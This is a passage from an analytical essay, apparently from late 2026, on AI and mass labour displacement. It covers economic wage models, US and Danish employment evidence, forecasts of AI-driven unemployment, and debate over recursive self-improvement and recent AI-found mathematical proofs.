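where *A* is the level of technology, *L* is labour and *K* is capital such as factories and railways. (The exponents here are illustrative.) In a competitive market, the wage equals what one more worker adds to output. If AI that can do any job makes the labour supply ten times as large while capital stays the same, the wage falls by 60%. A tenfold increase in capital would reverse the fall, and so would technology 2.5 times as productive.

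Land and energy are harder to expand. If land has an exponent of 0.1 and capital has an exponent of 0.3, wages fall 21% when labour and capital both grow tenfold. Barnett thinks innovation could plausibly outpace this effect for many years, but not forever, because technology has physical limits. He guesses that wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. These numbers are only guesses, but standard economics does not rule such wages out.

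### When machines can do all essential work

Korinek and Suh model how wages would change on the way to full automation. They rank tasks by complexity and assume that machines can do increasingly complex tasks over time. On any task a machine can do, they treat a unit of capital and a unit of labour as equally productive. They also assume that every task is necessary to some degree, so doing more of one is a poor substitute for doing another.

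Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do. Labour earns more than capital as long as

*K* / *L* > Φ / (1 − Φ)

Firms spread their capital over the automated tasks and their workers over the rest. While the inequality holds, each human task gets less labour than each automated task gets capital, so labour is scarcer and a worker earns more than a unit of capital. Once Φ is too high for the inequality to hold, there are too many workers for the remaining human tasks. Some of them move back to tasks that machines can do, and every worker's wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

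In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, the economy has ten units of capital for each unit of labour. Under their model's wage formula, pay rises to nearly seven times its starting level by the time machines can do 83% of tasks. It then falls by about 85%, returning to its starting level when machines can do 91%, even though output rises throughout. Rising wages would therefore be little reassurance, because in this example they rise fastest shortly before they collapse.

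Investment can prevent wages from collapsing, because more capital makes labour scarce again, but it has to keep up with automation. With the values Korinek and Suh choose, wages keep growing in the long run if machines take over less than 18% of the remaining human tasks each year, and collapse if the rate is higher. This cut-off is probably too high, because they assume that fully automated production yields output worth half its capital every year, which allows very fast investment.

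They simulate four scenarios:

- If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages grow roughly in step.
- If machines can do everything after 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before full automation. Output eventually grows by 18% a year.
- If machines can do everything after 5 years, the collapse comes after about 3.
- If AI automates many tasks quickly but a long tail of difficult ones remains, wages collapse and start to recover around the ninth year.

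In the last scenario, wages can collapse even though machines never learn to do everything, and the collapse can be temporary. It is therefore unclear how many years people would have to go without comparable work before it counts as mass displacement.

Korinek and Suh also show that a fixed resource such as minerals can lower wages even in the first scenario. If a tenth of income goes to the owners of that resource, wages peak after about 10 years, and labour stops being scarce after 25.

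Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, looks further ahead, to an economy where AI can do all work given enough computing power. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy and food is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

AI eventually takes part in all the bottleneck work. Comparative advantage does not reserve any of this work for people, because the number of people is roughly fixed while computing power keeps growing. If only people could do some essential task, that task would hold back everything else, so it would be profitable to use computers for it too. People can still work alongside the computers, but firms will pay them no more than it would cost to replace them with computing power.

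If *Q* is the economy's computing power and *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, labour's share of income is at most

*H* / (*Q* + *H*)

Labour can receive up to half of all income when *Q* equals *H*, but no more than about 1% when *Q* is a hundred times *H*. Each worker's pay need not fall as this happens. In an extension of the model where AI also does scientific research, wages keep rising as technology improves, which gives Smith's optimism some support. But output rises faster than wages, so labour's share of income still goes to zero.

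Restrepo concludes that average wages would be higher than before AGI, which seems to contradict Korinek and Suh. He argues that a group of workers could always set up a zone without AGI and produce what they produced before, so their labour in the wider economy must be worth at least as much. But the earlier economy in his comparison has no computing power, whereas workers in 2026 already use a great deal of equipment that they don't own and couldn't take with them. In Korinek and Suh's example, too, wages after the collapse are no lower than they were before any automation. Both models therefore allow wages to fall far from their peak.

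The models differ more over work that society reserves for people. Korinek and Suh find that wages could keep growing after machines become able to do everything if there are enough "nostalgic" jobs, such as those of priests and judges. They assume that society would refuse to automate these jobs however expensive human workers became. Restrepo finds that supplementary work offers stable jobs but not rising pay, because employers would automate it if it became too expensive. Laws that require human judges would make Korinek and Suh's assumption more realistic, but such laws seem unlikely to cover most of the workforce.

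An average can also hide the largest losses. In Restrepo's model, if better algorithms suddenly automate the last task that a group of workers can do, their pay drops at once. Meanwhile, workers whose tasks are still difficult to automate can earn a large premium for a time.

### What the labour-market markers miss

Korinek and Suh's model has no unemployment, and the only harm to workers is lower wages. Real labour markets adjust less smoothly, so displacement could appear in any of several statistics, each of which would miss some of it.

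| Marker | Definition | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | People without a job who are looking for one, as a share of everyone working or looking | People who have given up looking, and people who took much worse jobs |
| Employment-to-population ratio | Share of all adults who have a job | Why people are not working, and what the jobs pay |
| Hours | Paid hours per worker or per adult | Whether people wanted to work less |
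| Wages | Pay per hour after inflation | People with no job at all. The average can even rise when low-paid workers lose their jobs |
| Labour's share | Share of national income that goes to workers | Whether pay is rising, and how workers divide it |

Suppose that 60 of every 100 adults have jobs and 2.5 are looking for one, so unemployment is 4%. Machines then replace six of the workers, who give up looking for work. A tenth of all workers have lost their jobs, but unemployment rises only to 4.4% because it doesn't count people who have stopped looking. The employment-to-population ratio shows the loss much more clearly, falling from 60% to 54%. The ratio also falls when more people retire or study, however, so it needs to be adjusted for age.

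Labour's share of income, which has fallen to a record low in the United States, has a different weakness as a measure of displacement. In Restrepo's model, it can fall almost to zero without anyone taking a pay cut.

For scale, US unemployment was about 25% in 1933 and peaked at 10% in October 2009. In April 2020, during the first wave of Covid-19, it reached 14.7%, and employers cut 20.5 million jobs in a month (Beach, 2020). The employment-to-population ratio fell from about 60% to 51.3%.

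Machines caused none of these peaks. The figure for April 2020 missed many people who had lost their jobs but could not look for new ones during the pandemic. SHRM's *U.S. Loses Over 20 Million Jobs, Unemployment Rises to 14.7 Percent* quotes an estimate of 20.6% that includes later claims for unemployment benefits. But even the lower figure greatly overstated displacement. According to LMI Institute's *Observations on the Historic April Unemployment Rate*, 79% of the workers whose jobs the crisis had suspended or cut back still had a tie to their employer. Farm jobs, by contrast, almost vanished over a century in which every peak in unemployment had some other cause. The height of a peak is much less informative than what happens to people afterwards.

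A better marker would be how many displaced workers have jobs three years later and what share of their old pay they earn. This comes close to measuring the criterion directly, but the results would take three years and would leave out young people who never got a first job.

### Four test cases

If AI shares crashed, companies stopped building data centres and unemployment rose to 10%, as it did in 2009, many people would be unable to find comparable work. This would not be mass displacement, even though AI caused the crash, because people would have lost their jobs to a fall in spending rather than to machines, and most should find work again when spending recovered. The case would be harder to classify if firms used the slump to automate and then did not rehire. One sign of that would be output returning to its old path while employment stayed low, though hiring has also been slow after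 recessions that had nothing to do with AI.

Mass displacement can happen even when everyone has a job, if wages collapse for a large share of workers because machines can do their work. Wages collapse this way in Korinek and Suh's model. A translator who used to earn $60,000 a year and now earns $9,000 for the same hours has not found comparable work, even though the unemployment rate may be near zero. In practice, minimum wages and benefits would stop many people from taking such jobs. The same technology could then cause low wages in one country and low employment in another, so a marker based on only one of these would miss displacement that shows up as the other.

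People might also stop working because they are rich. If every adult received a large dividend from AI companies, the employment-to-population ratio could fall from 60% to 40% without any displacement. In that case, employers would have unfilled vacancies at the old rates of pay or higher. If vacancies were instead scarce and badly paid, workers would have been displaced, even if the dividend let them live comfortably. Barnett similarly distinguishes wages from welfare, and points out that people could live well on other income even if their labour was worth almost nothing. The two situations might be hard to tell apart because someone with a generous dividend may never find out whether anyone would hire them. The best evidence would come from people who still applied for jobs.

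The most difficult case is slow job loss. Suppose machines take over 40% of jobs in fifty years, or 0.8 percentage points of employment a year. That is slightly faster than American farming's loss of about 0.65 points a year between 1900 and 1930. Older workers could retire from the shrinking occupations and younger ones could avoid them, so few people would be dismissed. It would still be mass displacement if younger workers, unlike those who left farming, could not find comparable work elsewhere, even though no single year would look unusual and AI's pace would still be normal. Identifying it would require comparing generations, for example what 25-year-olds could earn in 2026 and in 2076.

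Over fifty years, the meaning of "comparable" pay also matters. If average income grows by 2% a year, it will be 2.7 times as high in 2076. A job that still paid the 2026 wage after inflation would meet the definition used here, but would pay little more than a third of what its holder would have earned if wages had kept pace with average income. The same problem arises in Restrepo's economy, where pay can hold steady while nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power. Restrepo thinks something important would be lost even if pay held steady. If half of all workers stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but in the AGI economy they "would not be missed". Someone could reasonably call that economy normal for workers if they care mainly about living standards, but not if they care about whether human work is needed.

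## What the labour market shows so far

The American labour market looks healthy by its unemployment rate, which fell from 4.5% to 4.0% in the year to November 2026, while the number of unemployed people fell from 7.8 million to 6.9 million, as Carbonaro reports in *What the latest jobs report means for workers in 2027* (2026). But employers cut 6,000 jobs that November, when economists had expected them to add 90,000. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) adds that the Labor Department lowered its earlier job counts for September and October by 78,000.

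### Fewer jobs and lower unemployment

Unemployment can fall without any new jobs if fewer people are looking for work. Economists allow for this with the break-even rate, the number of net new jobs a month that keeps the unemployment rate constant (Cheremukhin, Wilson and Zhou, *Break-even employment declines as unauthorized immigration outflows continue*). At 4% unemployment, a labour force that grows by a million people a year needs about 80,000 new jobs a month, while one that doesn't grow needs none.

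American labour force growth has slowed because the population is ageing and immigration has fallen sharply. Edelberg, Veuger and Watson (2026), in *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows in 2025 and 2026*, estimate that 10,000 to 295,000 more people left the country in 2025 than entered it. Axios' *Rock-bottom immigration rates leave mark on U.S. economy* (2026) describes a Federal Reserve analysis which found that the economy needs close to zero new jobs each month to keep unemployment steady. A small monthly loss of jobs therefore no longer reliably signals a downturn.

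Economists disagree about whether the labour force is shrinking. Official figures show that it lost 178,000 people in November and a million over the year, according to Rainey. In *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)* (Berger, 2026), the economist Guy Berger says he thinks the annual figure is misleading because the Bureau of Labor Statistics adopts new population estimates every January without revising earlier months, so the published series jumps for reasons unrelated to work. An experimental series from the same bureau corrects the earlier months and shows the labour force growing by 337,000.

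Unemployment fell by about 0.9 million people over the year, so the published figures imply that the number of people with jobs hardly changed, while the experimental figures imply that it rose by more than a million. Berger's argument seems right about the year as a whole. But in November, the number of unemployed fell by about as much as the labour force did, so people leaving the labour force may still explain that month's drop in unemployment. The share of people of prime working age who had a job stayed at 80.7%.

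Hourly wages grew by 3.0% over the year while prices rose by about 3.7%, so the average worker could buy slightly less. Wage growth was the slowest since May 2021. If a shortage of workers were the only reason for weak hiring, wages should be rising faster, so employers probably want fewer new workers too. Heather Long, the Navy Federal Credit Union economist, calls this a "low hire, low fire" labour market, in which people with jobs are fairly unlikely to lose them but people without jobs struggle to find one.

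### The missing office jobs

Unemployment can be low even if AI has reduced hiring. In a November 2026 report, *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimated that the United States had 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than past growth would suggest. The researchers explained that the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired (quoted in Irwin and Brown, *1m+ missing jobs*, 2026).

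To get this figure, the researchers extended the 2005–2019 growth path of white-collar employment to the present. That gives about 33.4 million jobs, compared with an actual 31.9 million. Nearly half the gap comes from a fall of about 700,000 in white-collar employment since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The other 800,000 are jobs employers would have added since then if employment had returned to the old path.

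The size of the gap depends heavily on the path assumed for employment without AI. If white-collar employment would have grown about 0.65 percentage points a year more slowly after 2019 even without AI, there would be no gap. Ageing and lower immigration could account for some of that slower growth. The researchers mention two other possible causes, higher interest rates and the reversal of a hiring spree during the pandemic. These fit the timing of the initial decline better than AI does, because it began five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, when few firms could have reorganised around it. AI is a more plausible reason why white-collar employment has not recovered since.

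In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job advertisements was 3 to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while in the broader economy it hardly changed. *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* (Ahn and Carollo, 2026) found that since language models arrived, the rates at which people find and switch jobs have fallen more for workers with high exposure to AI and high adoption of it than for others.

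### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees in any month. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure to AI, which is roughly how much of the work a language model could do or speed up.

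Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others, up from a 15% shortfall in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Across all ages, employment at these firms grew by about 6%, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues report no widespread displacement.

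Firms shrank these groups by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them. Base pay hardly changed. The losses were largest in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's model Claude to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it to help with their own work. This difference is the best reason to suspect AI, because higher interest rates would not obviously produce it.

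The table compares employment growth among 22- to 25-year-olds in the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI. The gap between the two groups depends heavily on the data and on which other factors an analyst adjusts for. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators, not as estimates of what AI has caused.

| Data and adjustment | Period | Gap in growth (percentage points) |
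|---|---|---|
| ADP, no adjustment | Nov 2022 to June 2026 | −18 |
| ADP, adjusted for interest rates | Nov 2022 to June 2026 | −18 |
| ADP, adjusted for remote work | Nov 2022 to June 2026 | −15 |
| ADP, adjusted for education | Nov 2022 to June 2026 | −9 |
| ADP, adjusted for all three | Nov 2022 to June 2026 | −8 |
| ADP, no adjustment | 2022 to 2024 | −13 |
| American Community Survey, no adjustment | 2022 to 2024 | −2 |

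Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, and with all three adjustments it is no longer statistically significant. This could mean that something other than AI hurt graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling during the pandemic. But AI may be best at the kind of written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, in which case adjusting for graduate share would remove part of AI's effect. The data are consistent with both explanations.

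The national survey is a stronger reason not to apply the 19% to the whole country. Its gap is about a sixth of ADP's over the same period and is statistically compatible with zero. The two sources give similar results for professional, information and financial services, where both show a gap of more than 20 points. Their results differ for education, health and public administration, perhaps partly because the Census Bureau changed its population weights. The decline in young people's office jobs therefore looks real, but ADP's data probably overstate what has happened in other kinds of work.

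Critics also point to trends that began before ChatGPT. Exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed early in the pandemic and have since lost about 30, so the first 13 points of the fall only reversed the earlier gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that this gain had already disappeared by November 2022, and that the decline continued for more than three years afterwards. This is a good answer to the claim that the whole pattern is an after-effect of the pandemic, but it doesn't identify what caused the later decline.

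The 19% gap also counts some people twice. If a graduate who would once have become a junior programmer becomes an electrician instead, employment falls in exposed jobs and rises in less exposed ones, and both changes widen the gap. Total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds at ADP's firms fell by only about 2%, although it grew in every older age group.

Mass displacement depends on whether those who moved found comparable work, and the evidence on graduates is somewhat worrying. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, finds that employment just after graduation fell by 5 percentage points for those with the degrees most exposed to AI. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment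 in the summer of 2026, even after counting people who wanted a job but had stopped looking. Both findings can be true because a graduate who takes a worse job is not unemployed.

### Why broader studies find so little

The Budget Lab at Yale looks for change across the whole economy. Its first study, described in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse*, covered the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the share of workers in highly exposed occupations should fall, and a larger share of the unemployed should come from those occupations. The study found neither change. The mix of occupations was changing slightly faster than it had after computers and the internet arrived, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release. EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the lab's October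 2026 update still found no link between AI use and employment or unemployment.

The Yale study compares its method to one that would notice a burning house but might miss a small fire on the stove. For example, suppose that 40% of workers are in highly exposed occupations and AI eliminates 1% of all jobs, all of them in those occupations. The exposed share would fall only to about 39.4%, which would be hard to tell from ordinary drift. Yale's results are therefore strong evidence against mass displacement but weak evidence against the losses that Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe.

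Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, asked 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations in Denmark whether they used AI, so they did not have to guess who was exposed. They linked the answers to official monthly records up to December 2024 and compared how the earnings and hours of users and non-users had changed since ChatGPT's release. They found no difference in either, and could rule out average effects on earnings larger than 2%. They also found no difference between firms that adopted AI and other firms.

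AI had changed what its users did at work. Most users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks, and some took on new ones such as checking AI output. Users were also slightly more likely to change occupation, often moving into IT support or clerical work, and the earnings of those who switched grew 12 percentage points faster than those of other Danish workers. This looks like the adjustment one would expect from a normal technology.

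The Danish study also casts doubt on the argument that AI is reducing jobs for young workers. Early-career jobs in exposed occupations declined in Denmark too, but the firms that adopted AI did not drive the decline. The ADP data are weaker evidence on this point because they don't record which firms use AI. They show only that young workers in exposed occupations fared worse in states where people use Claude most, and those states may differ in many other ways.

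However, the Danish records end two months before Anthropic released a preview of Claude Code, so they cover chatbots and hardly any agents. The comparison would also miss an effect shared by users and non-users. If AI made advertising copy cheap, for example, a copywriter who refused to use AI could lose as much income as one who used it.

### Customer support, radiologists and translators

Studies of a whole economy can miss a decline in one occupation. Customer support is a likely candidate because chatbots can answer many routine questions. Brynjolfsson and colleagues list it, along with software development, among the occupations exposed to AI where early-career employment has fallen substantially.

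This does not prove that AI took over their work. Payroll records do not show whether a firm handed its calls to a chatbot or to a call centre abroad. They also do not cover people who go to firms outside the sample, so they cannot show whether those people found comparable work.

Radiologists are the standard example used to warn against predicting the end of an occupation. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would soon read scans better. Brookings notes that AI can now outperform doctors in radiology, but that radiologists are busier and better paid than ever. A hospital still needs someone to take responsibility for a diagnosis and discuss it with other doctors, and cheaper scans may lead doctors to order more of them. Both reasons depend on AI being unable to do some of the necessary work, so the example is weak evidence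 about what would happen if AI could do all of a radiologist's job.

Translation could be a useful test of whether AI replaces workers, because customers pay mostly for the text, but payroll records like ADP's would miss losses among the many translators who are self-employed. A freelancer who loses half their commissions is neither dismissed nor unemployed. Brookings names writers and translators among the narrow groups for which AI's early effect is still uncertain, and whose experience might be an early sign of wider disruption.

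### Amodei's forecast

In the most prominent prediction of mass displacement, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (cited in Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, 2025 version). He also warned that unemployment could rise to 10 to 20% within one to five years.

The earliest date in that forecast passed in May 2026, and the latest is May 2030. Unemployment has fallen since Amodei spoke, and in November it was at its lowest since January 2025. To reach 10% by May 2030, the United States would need about 10 million more unemployed people, or roughly 250,000 more every month. That is possible, since unemployment rose faster than this between late 2007 and late 2009, from 5% to 10%. Reaching 20% would take about 650,000 more a month for nearly three and a half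 years, and no recession since the 1930s has come close to sustaining that rate.

Forecasters do not expect such a rise in unemployment to begin soon. Carbonaro lists three predictions of the unemployment rate for 2027, from JPMorgan, the Philadelphia Fed's survey of professional forecasters and the Congressional Budget Office, which range from 4.1 to 4.5%. Forecasters rarely predict sudden changes, though, so their predictions are only modest evidence against one.

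The prediction about entry-level jobs has been more accurate, at least about the direction of change. If the shortfall among young workers in exposed occupations kept widening as it did between July 2025 and June 2026, it would reach about 36% by May 2030. That would be a very large change for people starting their careers, but still less than half. The projection also relies on the dataset in which the gap looks unusually large.

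Anthropic's own economists are more cautious than Amodei was. Peter McCrory, its head of economics, wrote in July 2026 that he did not see a significant impact of AI on the US labour market (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*). In September the company published scenarios for 2030. In the extreme one, unemployment reaches nearly 12% and capital's share of national income rises from about 40% to nearly 55%, according to the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (2026, *Anthropic预测极端情况下AI或令美国失业率逼近12% 但业内仍存争议*). That unemployment rate is close to the bottom of Amodei's range.

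Amodei has not withdrawn the warning. In a June 2026 essay, he wrote that AI could well cause large and lasting job losses even if governments tried to soften them, and that such losses might be inherent in a technology that reproduces so much of human thinking. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the essay as mostly about what governments should do, such as insuring workers against pay cuts and collecting better labour statistics (*Anthropic CEO阿莫迪：AI可能会造成大规模、长期性的岗位流失*, 2026). The forecast has not failed yet, but nothing in its first eighteen months has supported the part about unemployment.

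### How large an effect could be hidden

AI probably explains part of the fall in hiring of young people for office work, but none of the studies establishes how large a part. The table shows how many American jobs AI would have eliminated if it were responsible for everything in each estimate, assuming about 164 million people in work. The last three rows treat 22- to 25-year-olds as a tenth of all workers, slightly more than their actual share.

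| If AI caused all of ... | Jobs | Share of employment |
|---|---|---|
| The white-collar shortfall | 1.5 million | 0.9% |
| The gap for young workers in ADP's data, applied to the whole country | 2 million | 1.2% |
| The same gap, halved to adjust for education | 1 million | 0.6% |
| The same gap, cut to a sixth to match the national survey | 0.3 million | 0.2% |

The estimates overlap, so adding them would overstate the effect. The figures for young workers also double-count people who moved to less exposed jobs. An effect of up to about 1% of employment therefore seems compatible with the evidence, and the true figure could well be much lower. If 1.5 million more people were looking for work, unemployment would be about 4.9%. That would be serious for the people concerned, but the rate would be within the range of ordinary years.

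Workers' accounts suggest that more people than this may have lost a job to AI at some point. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and about 6% said they had got a job that did not exist before AI. Across the workforce, 3% would be nearly 5 million people. Most of them must have found other work, because only 6.9 million Americans are unemployed for any reason. However, few people can be sure why an employer let them go, and people who were never hired because of AI would truthfully answer that they had not lost a job.

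The net figures might also hide larger job gains and losses. Companies are hiring people to build data centres and make equipment for them, and these jobs could be offsetting losses of office jobs. If so, the losses would become easier to see once the building boom slowed.

The most recent losses would be the hardest to detect. The Danish records end in 2024, and the August 2026 version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine* uses payroll data only up to June. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also publish monthly updates, but a few months of data would reveal a new effect only if it were large. The national totals are noisy too. In November, economists' forecast of job growth was off by 96,000. If AI were eliminating 50,000 jobs a month, errors of that size could easily obscure the loss for some time. Over a year, the loss would total 600,000 jobs, or nearly 0.4% of employment, which is a little over half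 the pace at which Americans left farming in the early twentieth century.

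## Whether a research speed-up or mass displacement is the better criterion

In late 2026, research at Anthropic runs at about twice its earlier pace, but AI can account for the loss of at most about 1% of American jobs, so the research speed-up has appeared without mass displacement. If faster research reliably leads to a transformed society, mass displacement has only been delayed. Otherwise, the speed-up may matter little outside the AI industry.

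### From self-improving AI to a transformed society

The argument that recursive self-improvement (RSI) would end AI's normality has three premises:

1. RSI produces AI that is better than people at AI research.
2. That AI soon produces strong AGI, which matches or beats top humans at virtually everything.
3. Strong AGI transforms society quickly.

*How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, an article from the careers non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes a scenario in which AI is still a long way from doing most jobs but turns out to be especially good at coding and AI research. Ten million digital researchers improve algorithms inside a datacentre, and less than a year later there are 300 million AIs smarter than people. Their owners set them to work making chips and robots, then on science, and then on automating the rest of the economy.

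The first premise is almost true by definition if RSI means that AI outperforms the researchers it replaces, but it is doubtful if RSI means only that AI improves AI. Narayanan expects near-term RSI to improve mainly qualities that a computer can score, such as speed and efficiency. An AI could make its successors ten times cheaper to run without making them better at judging which research to do. But cheaper AI also allows more copies to run, and the 80,000 Hours argument relies partly on growth in the number of digital researchers. The process would then sustain itself only if research labour grew fast enough to make up for the problems getting harder.

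The second premise seems the weakest. An AI can be excellent at training models without knowing what a good nurse or negotiator does, and much of that knowledge comes only from doing the work. But people learn most jobs from a few months or years of experience, so it is possible to learn from that little data, and finding a method is the kind of problem AI researchers work on. The premise is plausible if an AI that excels at research mostly needs better learning methods to become strong AGI, and much less plausible if it mostly needs time in hospitals and offices.

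Both camps accept the third premise if strong AGI arrives within the next decade. Physical work is the main complication. 80,000 Hours accepts that without robots the explosion would die down once more disembodied intelligence stopped being useful. It answers that car factories, which make about 90 million cars a year, could perhaps make at least 100 million human-sized robots a year if converted. That might be possible, but conversion would take time, and someone would first have to design a robot worth making.

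Each of the three premises can be likely even if the conclusion is not. Someone who is 70% confident in each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give this route to transformation a probability of only about 34%. That is high enough for a government to prepare, but too low to treat recursive self-improvement and AI ceasing to be a normal technology as the same event.

### Narayanan's four dimensions

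In the July 2026 lecture, Narayanan replies to this argument that people have merged four kinds of progress into one. These are recursive self-improvement (RSI); humanlike AI, which would have a human range of cognitive abilities; economically transformative AI, which could do a wide range of valuable tasks; and superintelligence, which would far exceed human abilities. Narayanan claims that none of the four implies any of the others. He compares AI researchers to explorers sailing for Hawaii, who can use one name for all the islands while they are far away but need separate names as they get close.

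He thinks the main obstacles lie outside the laboratory. A superintelligence trying to cure cancer would still have to test its treatments, which often takes thousands of patients and 10 to 15 years. Doctors and lawyers have tacit knowledge that nobody has made available to models. Regulations often forbid productive uses of AI, in many cases for good reasons.

Reliability is another obstacle. Narayanan's team tested agents that three leading companies had released over roughly two years. The agents' accuracy rose sharply, but their reliability rose by only 5 to 10 percentage points. An agent with 70% accuracy may succeed at the same 70% of tasks every time, in which case a firm can safely give it those tasks. Or it may have a 30% chance of failing at any task, in which case it would complete ten in a row less than 3% of the time. Narayanan was shocked that none of the benchmarks his team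 examined distinguished between these two kinds of agent.

Strong AGI would, by definition, be at least as reliable as top humans, and it could learn tacit knowledge on the job as a new employee does. Unreliability and missing tacit knowledge are therefore reasons to doubt that a laboratory can produce strong AGI, but not reasons to think that strong AGI would change society slowly.

Clinical trials would slow down even strong AGI, because nobody can observe a patient's ten-year survival in one year. But trials would delay medical progress more than they would limit it. If AI designed a hundred good drugs in 2027, patients might have to wait until about 2040 for them and would then get them all at once, which would not be a normal pace for hospitals.

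Narayanan also thinks that economically transformative AI is, in a sense, already here. Today's models could transform the economy without further improvement, once people clear the obstacles over a couple of decades, so he doesn't expect a future release to suddenly unlock the gains. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel disagrees, in a thread quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. Patel argues that the models' lack of some fundamental capabilities, rather than stodgy management, has kept large companies from transforming their work with them. Although Patel has a lower opinion of current models, his view is a bigger challenge to the normal-technology thesis, because a laboratory might supply the missing capabilities, perhaps through RSI, and firms could then change much faster than Narayanan expects.

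Narayanan and Kapoor concede, in a passage reprinted in the joint essay in Asterisk, that "it is more likely that we're wrong if RSI is achieved". This is consistent with the claim that none of the four dimensions implies another. One can make another more likely without implying it, as being tall makes a person more likely to be heavy. So even for the best-known defenders of the view that AI is a normal technology, RSI would be a sign that it had stopped being one, though they would deny that it is a criterion.

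### Code written and software released

Software is a good place to test whether obstacles outside the model hold back its effects, because programmers adopted AI agents early. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a platform where programmers share and manage code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier. Using the earlier year reduced the risk that developers in the comparison group were already using AI privately.

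Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools wrote about 17 times as many lines of code and made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes). But they worked on only 50% more projects and released only 30% more finished versions. Demirer and colleagues attribute this pattern to weak links. People still have to review, test and release the code, and more code is a poor substitute for that effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between code and human effort, even lower than the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer for the whole economy.

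The gains were even smaller when measured by how much people used the software. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release did not. A growing share of the apps had almost no users. The extra apps may be of poor quality, or users may need time to discover them.

The comparison between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair because the higher figure includes agents that work alone on an assigned task. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers did not estimate these agents' effect on releases, since the agents cannot release software themselves. Without them, coding activity rose by 140%, so most of the gap remains.

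A gap of about this size would follow from Narayanan's description of software engineering. He estimates that writing and debugging code was about a third of the job, and that the rest was deciding what to build and taking responsibility for delivering it. If AI made that third instantaneous and changed nothing else, an engineer could finish at most 1.5 times as much work.

The study is good evidence that large gains on one task can produce small gains in output. It is weaker evidence about AI companies, because it leaves out software that firms write for internal use. Code for training a model only needs to work for the few people who run it, and it doesn't have to reach users through an app store. The study also provides little evidence about strong AGI, which could do the reviewing and releasing too. Demirer expects better tools to remove some of the later bottlenecks, so the 30% may not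 last.

### What the proofs of 2026 show

Another reason Narayanan doubted that RSI would lead to humanlike AI was that AI is much better at tasks with checkable answers. He called creativity "the epitome of an unverifiable task", since nobody knows how to test it. Great scientific discoveries often come from a surprising connection between fields that seemed unrelated, and he said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to that. He allowed for a few exceptions in narrow domains and described his explanations as hypotheses.

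He gave the lecture on 9 July. Ten days later, AI disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about polynomials that dates from 1939. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* that the AI found a counterexample, which mathematicians had verified by the next morning. In September, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can "blow up" and give a fluid infinite speed. In October, OpenAI released hundreds of results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is NP-hard, and so almost certainly impractical.

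On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, calls it the most famous unsolved problem in mathematics.

At least within mathematics, Narayanan's remark about creativity now looks wrong. The October release also contained a proof of a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which human experts have since worked through. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), mathematicians had long expected such a proof to need new concepts, but it instead relies on hidden connections between old ones. That is close to Narayanan's description of a great discovery, although connecting ideas within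 mathematics may be easier than connecting separate sciences. The Unique Games proof seems more original. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said it introduces a completely new construction.

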